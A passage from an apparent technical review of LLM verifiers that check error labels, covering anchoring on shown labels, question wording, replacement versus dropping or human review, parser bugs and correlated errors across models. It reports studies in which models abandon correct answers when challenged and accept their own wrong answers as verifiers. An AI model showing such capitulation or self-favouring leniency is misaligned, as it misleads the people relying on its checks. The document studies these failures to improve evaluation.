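The test differs from a real verification step because the prompt presented the old label as background information and didn't ask GPT-4.1 to check it. Asking for a check could make a model more critical of the label, or could focus it on the label and increase the label's influence. The prompt also added an attempt number with the label, so the label may not account for the whole effect. The evidence comes from one model and one company's messages.

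The most important gap is that GPT-4.1 never saw the labels that the classifier got right. Anchoring should help there by discouraging the verifier from changing them. When GPT-4.1 was shown the classifier's wrong labels, it corrected 25 of them. To correct more labels than it spoiled, it would have had to keep at least 195 of the 219 right ones, or 89%. It agreed with 167 of those when it wasn't shown a label. Seeing the right labels would probably have raised that number, but nobody knows whether it would have reached 195.

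If it had, showing the label would have produced more accurate results than hiding it, even though showing it halved the number of corrections. Some anchoring could be useful when most first-pass labels are right, but it does more harm as the share of wrong labels grows.

### Asking a model to check a label

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, came closer to a real verification step, because one of their prompts asked LLMs to check labels. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, and the label identifies the acceptable one. One English benchmark labels "James is pleasant to flee from" acceptable and "James is apt to flee from" unacceptable, but only half of the human judges preferred the first.

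Tang and Qu counted a label as unsupported if no more than half of the human judges agreed with it. That gave them 19 unsupported labels among 348 English pairs and 112 among 1,693 pairs in Quebec French. Three LLMs then looked for these labels in three ways:

- **Forced choice:** The LLM picked the more natural sentence without seeing the label.
- **Rating:** The LLM rated each sentence separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers flagged the pair if the supposedly acceptable sentence didn't get the higher rating.
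- **Verification:** The prompt said which sentence had the label "acceptable" and asked whether most native speakers would agree.

In the results below, recall (which corresponds to s) is the share of unsupported labels that the LLM flagged. Precision is the share of flagged labels that were unsupported, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The ranges cover the three LLMs.

| Method | English: recall | English: precision | English: F1 | French: recall | French: precision | French: F1 |
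|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 0.09–0.20 | 0.21–0.36 | 0.148–0.223 | 0.38–0.46 | 0.28–0.33 | 0.325–0.364 |
| Rating | 0.38–0.52 | 0.09–0.19 | 0.150–0.254 | 0.68–0.75 | 0.14–0.18 | 0.238–0.291 |
| Verification | 0.28–0.40 | 0.10–0.19 | 0.153–0.244 | 0.47–0.67 | 0.14–0.24 | 0.229–0.321 |
| One human judge | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.239 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.304 |
| Three human judges | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.331 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.409 |

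Seeing the label didn't stop the LLMs from rejecting it. All three found more unsupported labels by verification than by forced choice. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 40% of the unsupported English labels by verification, up from 9% by forced choice. Seeing the label may not have caused the increase, because the question also changed. In forced choice, an LLM flags a pair only if it prefers the other sentence. In verification, it can also flag a pair because both sentences sound acceptable, or because neither does.

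Most of the flags were wrong. At those rates, Gemini would flag about 42 English pairs to find about 8 unsupported labels, so reversing every flagged label would correct about 8 and make about 34 correct ones wrong. At best, verification did about as well as a single human judge. Tang and Qu write that its F1 never exceeded a single judge's, but their table shows it slightly higher in two cases. Three human judges did better than every LLM in both languages.

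The researchers added the verification prompt after their main experiments. With only 19 unsupported labels in English, a few different answers from the verifier would change the recall noticeably. Precision was also low in French, which had more unsupported labels.

The wrong flags also tended to fall on harder pairs. Tang and Qu tested ten open language models on the two benchmarks. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the models' accuracy was 14 to 19 points lower on those that verification had wrongly flagged than on the rest. Deleting all the flagged pairs therefore made the benchmarks easier, raising the models' scores by 2.7 to 4.5 points more than deleting the same number of pairs at random.

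Some of this is ordinary difficulty, because the pairs that a single human judge wrongly flagged were also 13.7 points harder for the models. The gap for verification wasn't clearly larger than that, but the gaps for forced choice and rating were, which suggests that the validating LLMs and the tested models share some preferences that people don't have. In a Dutch replication, the pairs that verification wrongly flagged were harder for two of the three LLMs, but not clearly harder for the third, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

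An error-label verifier might similarly reject correct labels mainly on responses that LLMs find hard to follow, such as long eigenvalue calculations. An average confirmation rate would hide this, so it makes sense to measure the rate separately for each type of problem.

### Labels that say nothing about quality

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested labels that a judge should ignore. Five small open models each compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, a single LLM had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, but the labels attributed one to an LLM and the other to an older machine-learning system. The researchers called this the "true" condition. They also tried flipped labels, and placebo labels that looked credible but meant nothing.

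This is how often each judge preferred the first summary, out of 1,000 comparisons with the plain prompt:

| Judge | No labels | "True" labels | Flipped labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

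Without labels, the judges split roughly evenly. With the "true" labels, three chose the first summary every time. If the judges were favoring whichever summary was labeled "LLM", flipping the labels should have moved their choices to the second summary, but all five still preferred the first. The paper's main text accordingly reports almost no anchoring under flipped labels, while the appendix describes the same condition as strong anchoring. The counts show that adding labels changed the verdicts, but not that the judges followed what the labels said.

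When both summaries were identical, the judges called at least 976 of the 1,000 pairs a tie, whatever the labels. Labels may matter most when the text leaves the right answer unclear. That would make a verifier less reliable on borderline error labels, such as "sign error" versus "wrong method" for a formula that the model wrote backwards.

Tapwal and colleagues got much steadier verdicts by making the judge write down its evidence first. For each criterion, the judge quoted the relevant passages, scored the summaries using only those notes, and then ranked them. Gemma called 937 pairs a tie without labels and between 923 and 928 with them. Only telling the judge to consider the same criteria before deciding was much less effective. With that instruction, Gemma preferred the first summary 97 times without labels and 680 times with the "true" labels.

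Some of the steadiness comes from the ties, since a judge that rarely states a preference has few preferences to change. An error-label verifier has no equivalent of a tie, although it can flag a case. The study also reports no margins of error. In addition, a source label is easier to dismiss than an error label, which is a claim about the response. Still, the same order of work would suit a verifier. It could quote the first wrong step in the −42 response before ruling on "arithmetic error", and a stricter version would reveal the label only after the verifier had quoted the step.

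### What label-only checking achieves

Withholding the first judge's reasoning removes one source of influence on the verifier, but the verifier still sees the label. In the compliance test, a label without any reasoning cut corrections almost in half.

The label probably influences the verifier less when the verifier only compares two magnitudes than when it judges whether a method was fundamentally wrong. No study here has tested anchoring with questions like these.

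The verifier's explanations are unlikely to reveal that something it was shown biased its verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), stating a response's supposed source or date changed LLM judges' verdicts, but the judges' written reasons rarely mentioned the source or date.

A developer can measure the effect with a sample of responses that people have labelled, by having the verifier judge each response in three separate calls, one with the correct label, one with a plausible wrong label and one with no label. If the verifier calls −42 a sign error when it is given no label, but confirms "arithmetic error" when it is given that label, the label has changed its verdict. The calls with correct labels would also show how many of those labels the verifier keeps, a result missing from the compliance test.

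## Wording the check and acting on its verdict

A developer could show the verifier the −42 response with the label "arithmetic error" and ask, "Is this label correct?" The verifier would have to find the mistake, work out what "arithmetic error" covers and decide whether the label fits. It could reasonably answer yes, because the response gets a subtraction wrong. A narrower question, "Does −42 have the same magnitude as 42?", requires almost no interpretation.

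*Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (Li, Mohamud and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to the vague question. GPT-4o-mini picked the better answer in 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct choices, and was right 61.7% of the time. Four LLMs then each reviewed every judgment separately, using general criteria such as accuracy, logical soundness and fairness, and labeled it "correct" or "wrong". Depending on the LLM, 61.6% to 63.4% of the judgments it labeled correct were correct, so keeping only those judgments was little or no better than keeping them all.

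A challenge that asks no specific question can make a model's answers worse. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, had two small models answer trivia questions, then challenged them with lines such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models swapped a correct answer for a wrong one 42% to 43% of the time, but a wrong answer for the right one only about 13% of the time. Larger models may be better at keeping correct answers, but such a challenge gives them nothing new to check either.

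### Turning a definition into a question

*MEVINCE* (She, Liu et al., 2026) studies systems that read a report about a piece of malware and list the attack techniques it describes. One LLM system generated a claim that the malware had arrived as an email attachment, although the report described its route as unknown. It also generated a claim that the malware had packed stolen data into an archive, when the report mentioned only that the malware sent the data to a server.

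Suppose a taxonomy for such mistakes has two labels, "contradicted claim" (the response conflicts with the report) and "unsupported claim" (the response goes beyond the report). The attachment claim arguably fits both definitions. A developer could sharpen them like this:

1. **Find something a reader could point to.** A contradiction requires a sentence in the report that can't be true if the claim is true.
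2. **Ask for it.** "Which sentence in the report can't be true if this claim is true? Quote it, or answer 'none'."
3. **Write the boundary rule.** If there is such a sentence, the label is "contradicted claim". If there isn't, and nothing in the report establishes the claim, the label is "unsupported claim".
4. **Try a hard case.** The malware could have arrived by email even though the analysts didn't know it, so the rule needs another line: "A statement that something is unknown doesn't contradict a claim about it."

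Both claims about the malware now get the label "unsupported claim". The fourth step matters most, because with only the first three, one verifier could still treat "unknown" as a contradiction and another could treat it as a gap.

The system built by She and colleagues stores similar information for each of 651 attack techniques. Each technique's profile lists the evidence a report must contain and the technique's "confusers", plausible alternatives that differ in their defining behavior. Checking an answer through separate questions is an older idea. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), a model drafts an answer, plans questions that could expose mistakes in it, answers them and revises the draft.

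There is some direct evidence that better questions help. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) rewrote a 21-question checklist for judging how well studies report a statistical method. One question was whether a study gave the number of cases per class "for all models tested". LLMs often found the numbers for some models and answered yes, while human experts answered no. The researchers split this question into one about the final model and one about all the models. They also replaced vague terms with features a reader could observe in the text.

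On a set of 38 studies, agreement among five LLMs and one human expert rose from 0.41 to 0.60 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure like Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. The new wording doesn't account for the whole increase, because the researchers also dropped four questions, including one on which the LLMs matched the expert only about 10% of the time, and converted the expert's old answers to fit the new checklist instead of collecting new ones. Still, splitting compound questions takes little work. The hallucination question in LinAlg-Bench joins three conditions with "or", and a verifier could answer them one at a time.

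### What else the prompt requests

A verifier can be stricter when it gives its verdict before its reasoning. In *BitsAI-CR*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained an LLM at ByteDance to filter code-review comments written by another LLM. When the filter wrote its reasoning first, it discarded 30% of the comments in a test set of 400, and 65.8% of those it kept were right. When it gave its verdict first, it discarded 55%, and 77.1% of those it kept were right, but recall, the share of good comments it kept, fell from 81.8% to 69.0%. ByteDance chose the verdict-first version because it wanted precision and because that version took 1.7 seconds per comment instead of 31.

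Asking the verifier for more than a verdict can also change the verdict. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) found that reviewers raised more false alarms when the prompt requested an explanation and a fix along with the decision than when it requested the decision alone. Perhaps a model that has to propose a fix is more likely to report a fault. A verifier that must always fill in a "replacement label" field could have the same problem. A developer could request the replacement in a separate call, only after a rejection, but the paper describes the equivalent design for code review as untested.

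### Checks that belong in ordinary code

Some questions need no LLM at all once they are specific enough.

| Check | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Truncated response | Looks for a final answer in the required place |
| Sign error or arithmetic error | Compares the magnitudes of two numbers |
| Misread input | Compares the matrix that the model copied out with the original |
| Evidence for a verdict | Searches the response for the words that the verifier quoted |
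| Replacement label | Looks it up in the taxonomy |

Code still needs the right inputs. For a response like the earlier 48 + 6 = 54, an LLM should first find the wrong step and extract the two values at that step. The script can then compare them.

Code is particularly good at detecting missing content. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) tested an LLM judge and a system that does some of its checks in code on deliberately damaged analyses of software vulnerabilities. The LLM tended to miss gaps surrounded by fluent writing, while the code found them. When an analysis openly contradicted its own verdict, the LLM judge and the system did about equally well, catching 98.8% and 100% of cases.

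She and colleagues ran a rule-based check after the LLM's decision to confirm that the evidence the LLM cited exists and meets the requirements for the technique. Across 55 malware reports, the check removed 25 false positives and only 3 correct labels, though average precision rose only slightly, from 0.366 to 0.384.

Running a program can settle more questions than comparing strings can. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) uses an LLM reviewer's proposed fix to test whether its complaint was justified. On one benchmark, this cut the share of correct programs that Claude 4.5 Sonnet rejected from 46.0% to 8.7%, but raised the share of faulty programs it accepted from 1.9% to 3.1%. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, a later replication, points out that a new code change may not come with tests as good as a benchmark's. Linear algebra avoids this problem because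 SymPy can compute the right value.

### Replacing rejected labels

Once the verifier has rejected a label, the pipeline can replace it, drop the response from the analysis or send it to a person.

With replacement, the earlier formula gives the accuracy after the check:

accuracy after replacement = p × t + (1 − p) × s × c

Subtracting the original accuracy, p, gives the change:

change = (1 − p) × s × c − p × (1 − t)

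The first term is the share of labels that the verifier repairs, and the second is the share that it spoils. Replacement therefore improves accuracy only if

(1 − p) × s × c > p × (1 − t)

Suppose a verifier confirms 96% of right labels (t = 0.96), rejects 25% of wrong ones (s = 0.25) and picks the right replacement 70% of the time (c = 0.7). This is what it does to 1,000 labels from two different first-pass judges:

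| | First-pass accuracy 80% | First-pass accuracy 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels repaired | 35 | about 9 |
| Right labels spoiled | 32 | 38 |
| Accuracy after replacement | 80.3% | 92.1% |
| Change | +0.3 points | −2.9 points |

The same verifier slightly helps the weaker judge but clearly harms the better one, which leaves only 50 wrong labels to fix and 950 correct ones to spoil. Even if the verifier always chose the right replacement, it would fix only 12 or 13 labels and still spoil 38. To break even, it would have to confirm about 99.1% of the correct labels.

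The verifier rejects 25% of wrong labels and 4% of right ones, so it is 6.25 times as likely to reject a wrong label. That ratio needs to be at least 5.7 with the weaker judge and 27 with the better one. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) derive the same kind of threshold for models that revise their own answers. Their version has an extra term because a right answer can stay right after revision, whereas replacing the only right label always produces a wrong one.

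Solving the condition for p gives the first-pass accuracy at which this verifier stops helping:

break-even accuracy = (s × c) / (1 − t + s × c) = 0.175 / 0.215, or about 81.4%

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* derives the same expression for the accuracy a model approaches when it corrects itself repeatedly at constant rates. So if a developer ran this verifier repeatedly, labels that started at 80% accuracy would never exceed 81.4%, and labels that started at 95% would fall towards that figure.

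### Dropping them or sending them to a person

The other two policies give better results with the same verifier. The figures below assume that the person is always right.

| Policy | First-pass accuracy 80% | First-pass accuracy 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | 80.3% of 1,000 labels | 92.1% of 1,000 labels |
| Drop | 83.7% of 918 labels | 96.1% of about 950 labels |
| Send to a person | 85.0% of 1,000 labels, with 82 to read | 96.3% of 1,000 labels, with about 51 to read |

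Dropping the labels that the verifier rejects makes the remaining labels more accurate whenever the verifier confirms right labels more often than wrong ones, which is a much easier condition to meet. But it also removes some failures from the counts, and may remove more of one kind than another. If the verifier rejects mostly "wrong method" labels, wrong methods will look rarer than they are.

Sending rejected labels to a person avoids this, but when most of the judge's labels are right, the person spends most of their time reviewing correct ones. With the better judge, about three quarters of the rejected labels were correct. *HALLMARK* (2026), which evaluates tools for spotting fabricated citations, calculates that if 2% of citations are fabricated, only about 16% of the best verifier's alarms are correct. It recommends a tool that catches more fabrications, despite its extra false alarms,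 when people will review the results or when a miss would be very harmful.

A pipeline can also mix the policies. If a boundary rule leaves only one possible replacement, as the Magnitude Rule does for −42, the software can make the change. It can send everything else to a person, whereas LinAlg-Bench keeps the first label.

### How much dropping loses in practice

Li, Mohamud and colleagues had more success when they had models score each judgment from 1 to 5 and kept only judgments that scored above 4.5. When GPT-4o-mini scored its own judgments, precision (the share of kept judgments that were right) rose from 61.7% to 68.9%. It rose to 77.3% with a "majority vote" of GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which in practice required both models to score a judgment above the threshold.

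The paper doesn't report how many judgments the vote kept, but its percentages imply an upper limit. For example, GPT-4o-mini judged 25 of the 42 coding questions correctly, and the precision after voting was 85.71%. The largest selection that fits both figures is 24 right judgments out of 28. The same calculation for all four subjects gives at most 234 of the 350 judgments (67%). The vote therefore discarded at least 116 judgments, including at least 35 of the 216 right ones. The overall precision also weights each subject by its size before the vote, so the precision of all the kept judgments pooled together could differ somewhat.

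Software security provides clearer figures on what a filter loses. Programs that scan code for bugs produce many false alarms, and developers increasingly use LLMs to remove them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, compared several methods on 200 warnings about Android drivers, of which 40 were real bugs and 160 were false alarms. All of these results are with GPT-5.5:

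| Method | What makes the final decision | False alarms removed | Real bugs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | LLM | 124 of 160 | 18 of 40 |
| Codex with a warning about missed bugs | LLM | 123 of 160 | 11 of 40 |
| BugLens | LLM | 127 of 160 | 14 of 40 |
| EVIDENT | Program analysis | 102 of 160 | 0 of 40 |

The warning instructed Codex, a coding agent, to make avoiding missed bugs its top priority and to keep a bug warning when in doubt. With this instruction, Codex kept seven more real bugs and only one more false alarm, which is a very good result for a change of wording. But it still discarded more than a quarter of the real bugs.

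In EVIDENT, the LLM writes a small program that recreates the conditions around the suspicious code, and conventional analysis software determines whether the error can occur there. When the researchers gave the final decision back to the LLM, the system removed 98 false alarms but also hid 4 real bugs. BugLens hid 14 real bugs, yet its overall accuracy was higher, 76.5% against EVIDENT's 71.0%, because false alarms outnumbered bugs four to one. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have chosen BugLens.

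These losses can also be very uneven across error types. In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), the best LLM agent wrongly dismissed 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities, or 22%. It missed only 1.1% of SQL injection cases, where an attacker slips database commands into an input, but a much higher share of those that required specialist knowledge, such as whether an algorithm was strong enough. Counts of vulnerabilities by type would therefore be badly distorted after this filter.

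In other studies, a second check also raised precision and lowered recall. Sun and colleagues' filter raised precision from 57.0% to 65.6% and lowered recall from 45.5% to 39.8%. In *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), a verifier reduced the share of false reports from 86% to 49% with Claude Haiku 4.5. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the verifier also reduced the share of real vulnerabilities found from 92% to 79%.

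A check can remove false positives without losing much recall. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) found that an LLM combined with program analysis removed 94% to 98% of false alarms at one company while keeping recall high. The study closest to error labelling is *AndroidFlux* (2026), in which one LLM call looks for an agent's first mistake on a phone and a second call checks each suspected mistake against the resulting screen. The second call raised precision from 87.2% to 90.8% and left recall essentially unchanged. It may have helped that the second call had concrete evidence to check against.

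Some reported gains may partly reflect how researchers measured them. *ABSENTIA* (2026), which looks for broken access controls in web applications, added a pass that tries to disprove each finding. When an LLM judged the findings, this pass raised precision from 40.5% to 50.8%. A security expert who reviewed a sample without seeing the LLM's verdicts confirmed 42% of the findings from the system with the extra pass and 43% from the one without it.

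### Reading the verdict correctly

The pipeline also has to convert the verifier's text into a verdict, and a small bug in this step can turn rejections into confirmations. Aamir and Bin Adil used Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade answers as CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. Their first run produced 190 CORRECT verdicts, 10 RETRACTED, and no INCORRECT or UNCLEAR. This implied that a model with 1.5 billion parameters had answered every trivia question correctly at the first attempt, which the researchers knew was wrong because they had read transcripts containing incorrect answers.

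Their software searched for "CORRECT" first, and the word "INCORRECT" contains it. The logic was roughly this:

```
if "CORRECT" in output:
    verdict = CORRECT
elif "INCORRECT" in output:
    verdict = INCORRECT      # the program never gets here
```

They fixed the bug by matching whole words and testing for "INCORRECT" first. In an error-label pipeline, the same bug would make the verifier appear to agree with every label. It could also occur with "confirmed" and "unconfirmed", because the second word contains the first. Before using any results, a developer should add a few obviously wrong labels and count how often each verdict occurs. If the software records no rejections even for those labels, either the parser or the verifier is broken, and the developer can find out which by reading the verifier's saved replies.

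Sometimes the reply contains no usable verdict. *QASecClaw* (2026), a system for filtering security warnings, keeps the whole batch if the LLM's reply is malformed or arrives too late. That makes sense when the main danger is hiding a real vulnerability. But a pipeline that keeps the first-pass label after a failed call, without recording the failure, will count it as a confirmation. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) records invalid output separately from "UNKNOWN", its verdict for cases with too little evidence, and never changes an answer because of an "UNKNOWN". An error-label pipeline could also handle invalid replies separately, by retrying them and flagging the ones that fail again.

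First-pass replies can be unreadable too, which can make a verifier look better than it is. Chen and colleagues separately measured the gains from changed answers and the gains from answers that software could read only after revision. In an exploratory test of two very large models, self-revision raised accuracy by up to 27.5 percentage points, but the net gain among answers that were readable both times was zero. The same could happen with labels. If 30 of 1,000 first-pass replies contain no label and the verifier supplies the right one for 25 of them, accuracy rises by 2.5 points even if the verifier corrects no wrong labels. Rerunning the first pass on those 30 responses might have worked as well.

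## Choosing the model that does the check

The developer must also choose a verifier model. They could send the −42 response labelled "arithmetic error" back to the model that labelled it, in a fresh session, or to a different model.

A different model may not make the same mistakes as the first-pass judge, so it should reject more wrong labels, which raises s.

The argument against using a different model is that it may apply the taxonomy differently. For example, it might treat any formula written backwards as "wrong method" and change a correct "sign error" label. It might also be stricter and reject more labels of every kind. Either would lower t, which does a lot of harm when most first-pass labels are right.

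### A direct comparison on tutoring transcripts

*AI Annotation Orchestration* tested both options on 1,881 utterances from 30 online maths tutoring sessions. Each tutor utterance got one of 11 labels. Some labels were easy to recognize, such as "giving praise". Others depended on what the tutor was trying to do, such as "prompting" (asking a question that moves the problem forward), "probing student thinking" (asking students to explain their reasoning) and "revoicing" (restating a student's idea).

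GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Sonnet first labelled the utterances without any check. Each model then reviewed its own labels against the definitions and examples, and kept or revised each one. Each also reviewed the other two models' labels and rationales, which made six cross-model pairs.

Mean kappa with the reference labels was 0.32 without a check, 0.64 after self-checking and 0.44 after cross-checking. Each model did a third of the checking in both conditions, so the lower kappa after cross-checking can't be due to a weak model having done more of the checking.

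Self-checking raised kappa most for the hardest labels, which were prompting, revoicing and probing. Without a check, kappa for these labels was often below 0.20. Agreement on prompting and revoicing was still only slight to moderate after self-checking. Kappa for praise and emotional support was already above 0.60 and improved only a little.

Cross-checking helped or hurt depending on which model checked which. The researchers plot the results for every pair, but their written account covers only four of the six:

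| First-pass judge | Verifier | Reported effect on agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Gemini | Often higher, especially for explanations and probing |
| GPT | Claude | Lower on several labels in one passage, consistently higher on prompting and probing in another |
| Gemini | GPT | Often lower |
| Gemini | Claude | Often lower |
| Claude | GPT | Not described separately |
| GPT | Gemini | Not described separately |

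The paper contradicts itself on the second row, Claude checking GPT. The results and discussion give this as an example of a harmful pairing, but another part of the results lists it among the pairings that consistently help.

### Problems with the tutoring result

Gemini 2.5 Flash helped make the reference labels. It and one researcher each labelled the transcripts, and the 1,380 labels on which they agreed were added to the reference without further review. An outside reviewer decided the other 501 without knowing which labels were Gemini's, and chose Gemini's 53.23% of the time. Gemini's original labels therefore match about 88% of the reference.

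The researchers argue that this didn't favor Gemini, because it did no better than the other models when it labelled the utterances without a check. But that result is strange, because Gemini had already produced labels that matched 88% of the reference, and in the experiment it was one of three models that averaged a kappa of 0.32. Kappa is usually lower than raw agreement, especially for rare labels, but probably not by that much. Something about the experiment's first pass may have made Gemini's labels unusually poor, which would have left more room for a check to improve them. After checking its own labels, Gemini reached a kappa of 0.77, the highest of the three, but it may simply have returned to the labels it had helped to put in the reference.

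The averages don't add up either. If the mean after self-checking was 0.64, with Gemini at 0.77 and GPT at 0.73, then Claude must have been at about 0.42:

3 × 0.64 − 0.77 − 0.73 = 0.42

The researchers write that all three models exceeded 0.60, but the mean would then be at least 0.70. If 0.42 is right, Claude's self-checked labels were slightly worse than the average cross-checked ones, and the advice to use self-checking by default is based on results from two models.

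When the models checked their own labels, they also read the definitions a second time and were told to compare each label with them. The study didn't have the models label everything again from scratch, so the gain may come from the second reading rather than the checking. The results are reasonable evidence that a second pass can improve a weak first pass, but much weaker evidence that the same model should do both.

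### What strong models get wrong as verifiers

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on a task closer to verifying error labels. Each model read a long response and decided whether it met one requirement. The benchmark has 1,615 cases about research reports and 843 about the work of coding agents. Two groups of people independently labelled every case and agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers settled the rest.

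Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest balanced accuracy on the research reports (94.7%), and GPT-5.4 had the highest on coding (89.4%). Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to requirements that a response met and requirements that it failed. The errors of these two models and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding.

The researchers read the wrong verdicts and found two main kinds of error:

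- **Accepting partial evidence:** The verifier treats a response that meets part of a requirement as if it met all of it. An error-label verifier might confirm "memory loss" because a value changed, without checking that the model had first stated it correctly.
- **Adding requirements:** The verifier demands something that the requirement doesn't mention. It might reject "sign error" for −42 because the working doesn't show where the sign changed, although the definition only concerns magnitudes.

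The first kind of error makes a verifier too permissive, which lowers s, and the second makes it too strict, which lowers t. On coding, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini and Claude sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was permissive and accepted near-matches, while Claude was strict about facts and formatting. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that was strict on one taxonomy will be strict on a new one.

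Rewording the prompt doesn't reliably fix strictness. When Peng and colleagues told models to accept only explicit and complete evidence, Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding rose by 11.8 points and Kimi K2.6's fell by 9.2. These figures are rough because they come from a fifth of the benchmark, but the instruction clearly affected the two models differently.

### How often different models make the same mistake

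The three models' errors overlap by 16% on research reports and 21% on coding, three to four times as much as they would by chance. This assumes that the overlap is the number of errors two models share, divided by the number that either of them makes. Independent errors at the same rates would then overlap by about 4% on research reports and 7% on coding. On the same assumption, when one model is wrong, another is also wrong about 28% of the time on research reports and 34% on coding, so a second model would still be right in most of the cases the first gets wrong.

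Most other measurements are less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another set, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

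Choosing a model from a different company is therefore a poor guide to whether its errors will differ. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors, with a correlation of 0.60 compared with an average of 0.39. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven companies reduced the panel from the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes to 1.93, because the best judges failed on the same hard items.

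Several 2025 and 2026 studies point the same way:

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%.
- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 confident errors by a cheaper type of judge and gave the same cases to three LLMs. The LLMs repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when independent judges would have done so in about 121.
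- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
- On everyday calculations, the correlations between five models' answer patterns in *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) ran from about 0.38 to 0.65.

These studies measure different things. A yes-or-no requirement has only one wrong verdict, so two models that are both wrong must agree. With ten error labels, they can choose different wrong labels. A verifier that rejects a wrong label still helps, even if its replacement is also wrong.

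The quality of the reference labels probably explains part of the gap too. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original requirements because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify. Where such cases remain, models can agree with each other and disagree with a questionable reference. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* suggests, as one possible explanation, that the judges all followed the written criterion and missed human labels that departed from it. But ambiguity can't explain the whole gap, because Kohli's nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed.

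For error labels, this suggests that clear definitions and boundary rules would make a second model more useful, since fewer of the remaining mistakes would come from wording that misleads every model. No study here has tested that. All these overlap figures come from models that judged independently, but a verifier sees the first label, and anchoring could make it repeat mistakes it wouldn't have made alone.

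### Whether models go easy on their own mistakes

A model keeps the same knowledge and habits even in a fresh session. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh session and without being told which model had written them. For every model, the odds of accepting its own wrong answers were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as the odds of accepting other models' wrong answers. These figures account for how lenient each model was as a verifier and how convincing each model's mistakes were.

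Hiding the wrong answers from the models didn't solve the problem, because when they tried the same questions again, 79.0% of the new answers were the same as the old ones or compatible with them. If error labels work the same way, asking the first-pass judge to relabel −42 from scratch would usually produce "arithmetic error" again.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) found a similar pattern in a study of 37 models and nine benchmarks. Verifiers helped most when they checked solutions from a different model family and least when they checked their own. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled the ones it was checking, the more wrong solutions it accepted.

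They measured how much a verifier helps by its "verifier gain", the accuracy of the solutions it accepts minus the accuracy of all solutions. This measure suits a pipeline that drops rejected labels, but it can mislead a developer who plans to replace them, because it doesn't count the correct labels that the verifier would replace with wrong ones.

A model can also be worse at recognizing correct work when another model wrote it. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of its own correct solutions but only 85.1% of GPT-5's. Both models were worst at rejecting wrong solutions when Gemini had written them, so some errors are hard for either model to detect. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker verifier, couldn't find the errors in stronger models' work.

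In Song's experiment, the gain from adding a different model may have come from that model being a better reviewer. The same model in a fresh session plus GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of 150 planted errors, while two reviews by the same model found 42.7%. Song could compare the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on 145 of the errors. The mixed pair found 82 and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer, had a lower F1 than the same model in a fresh session (24.0% against 28.6%).

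The other models also introduced their own errors. A keyword search attributed 187 of their 1,995 false alarms to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Most of these were claims that some feature or tool didn't exist. An error-label verifier could similarly label a valid but unfamiliar way of computing a determinant "wrong method".

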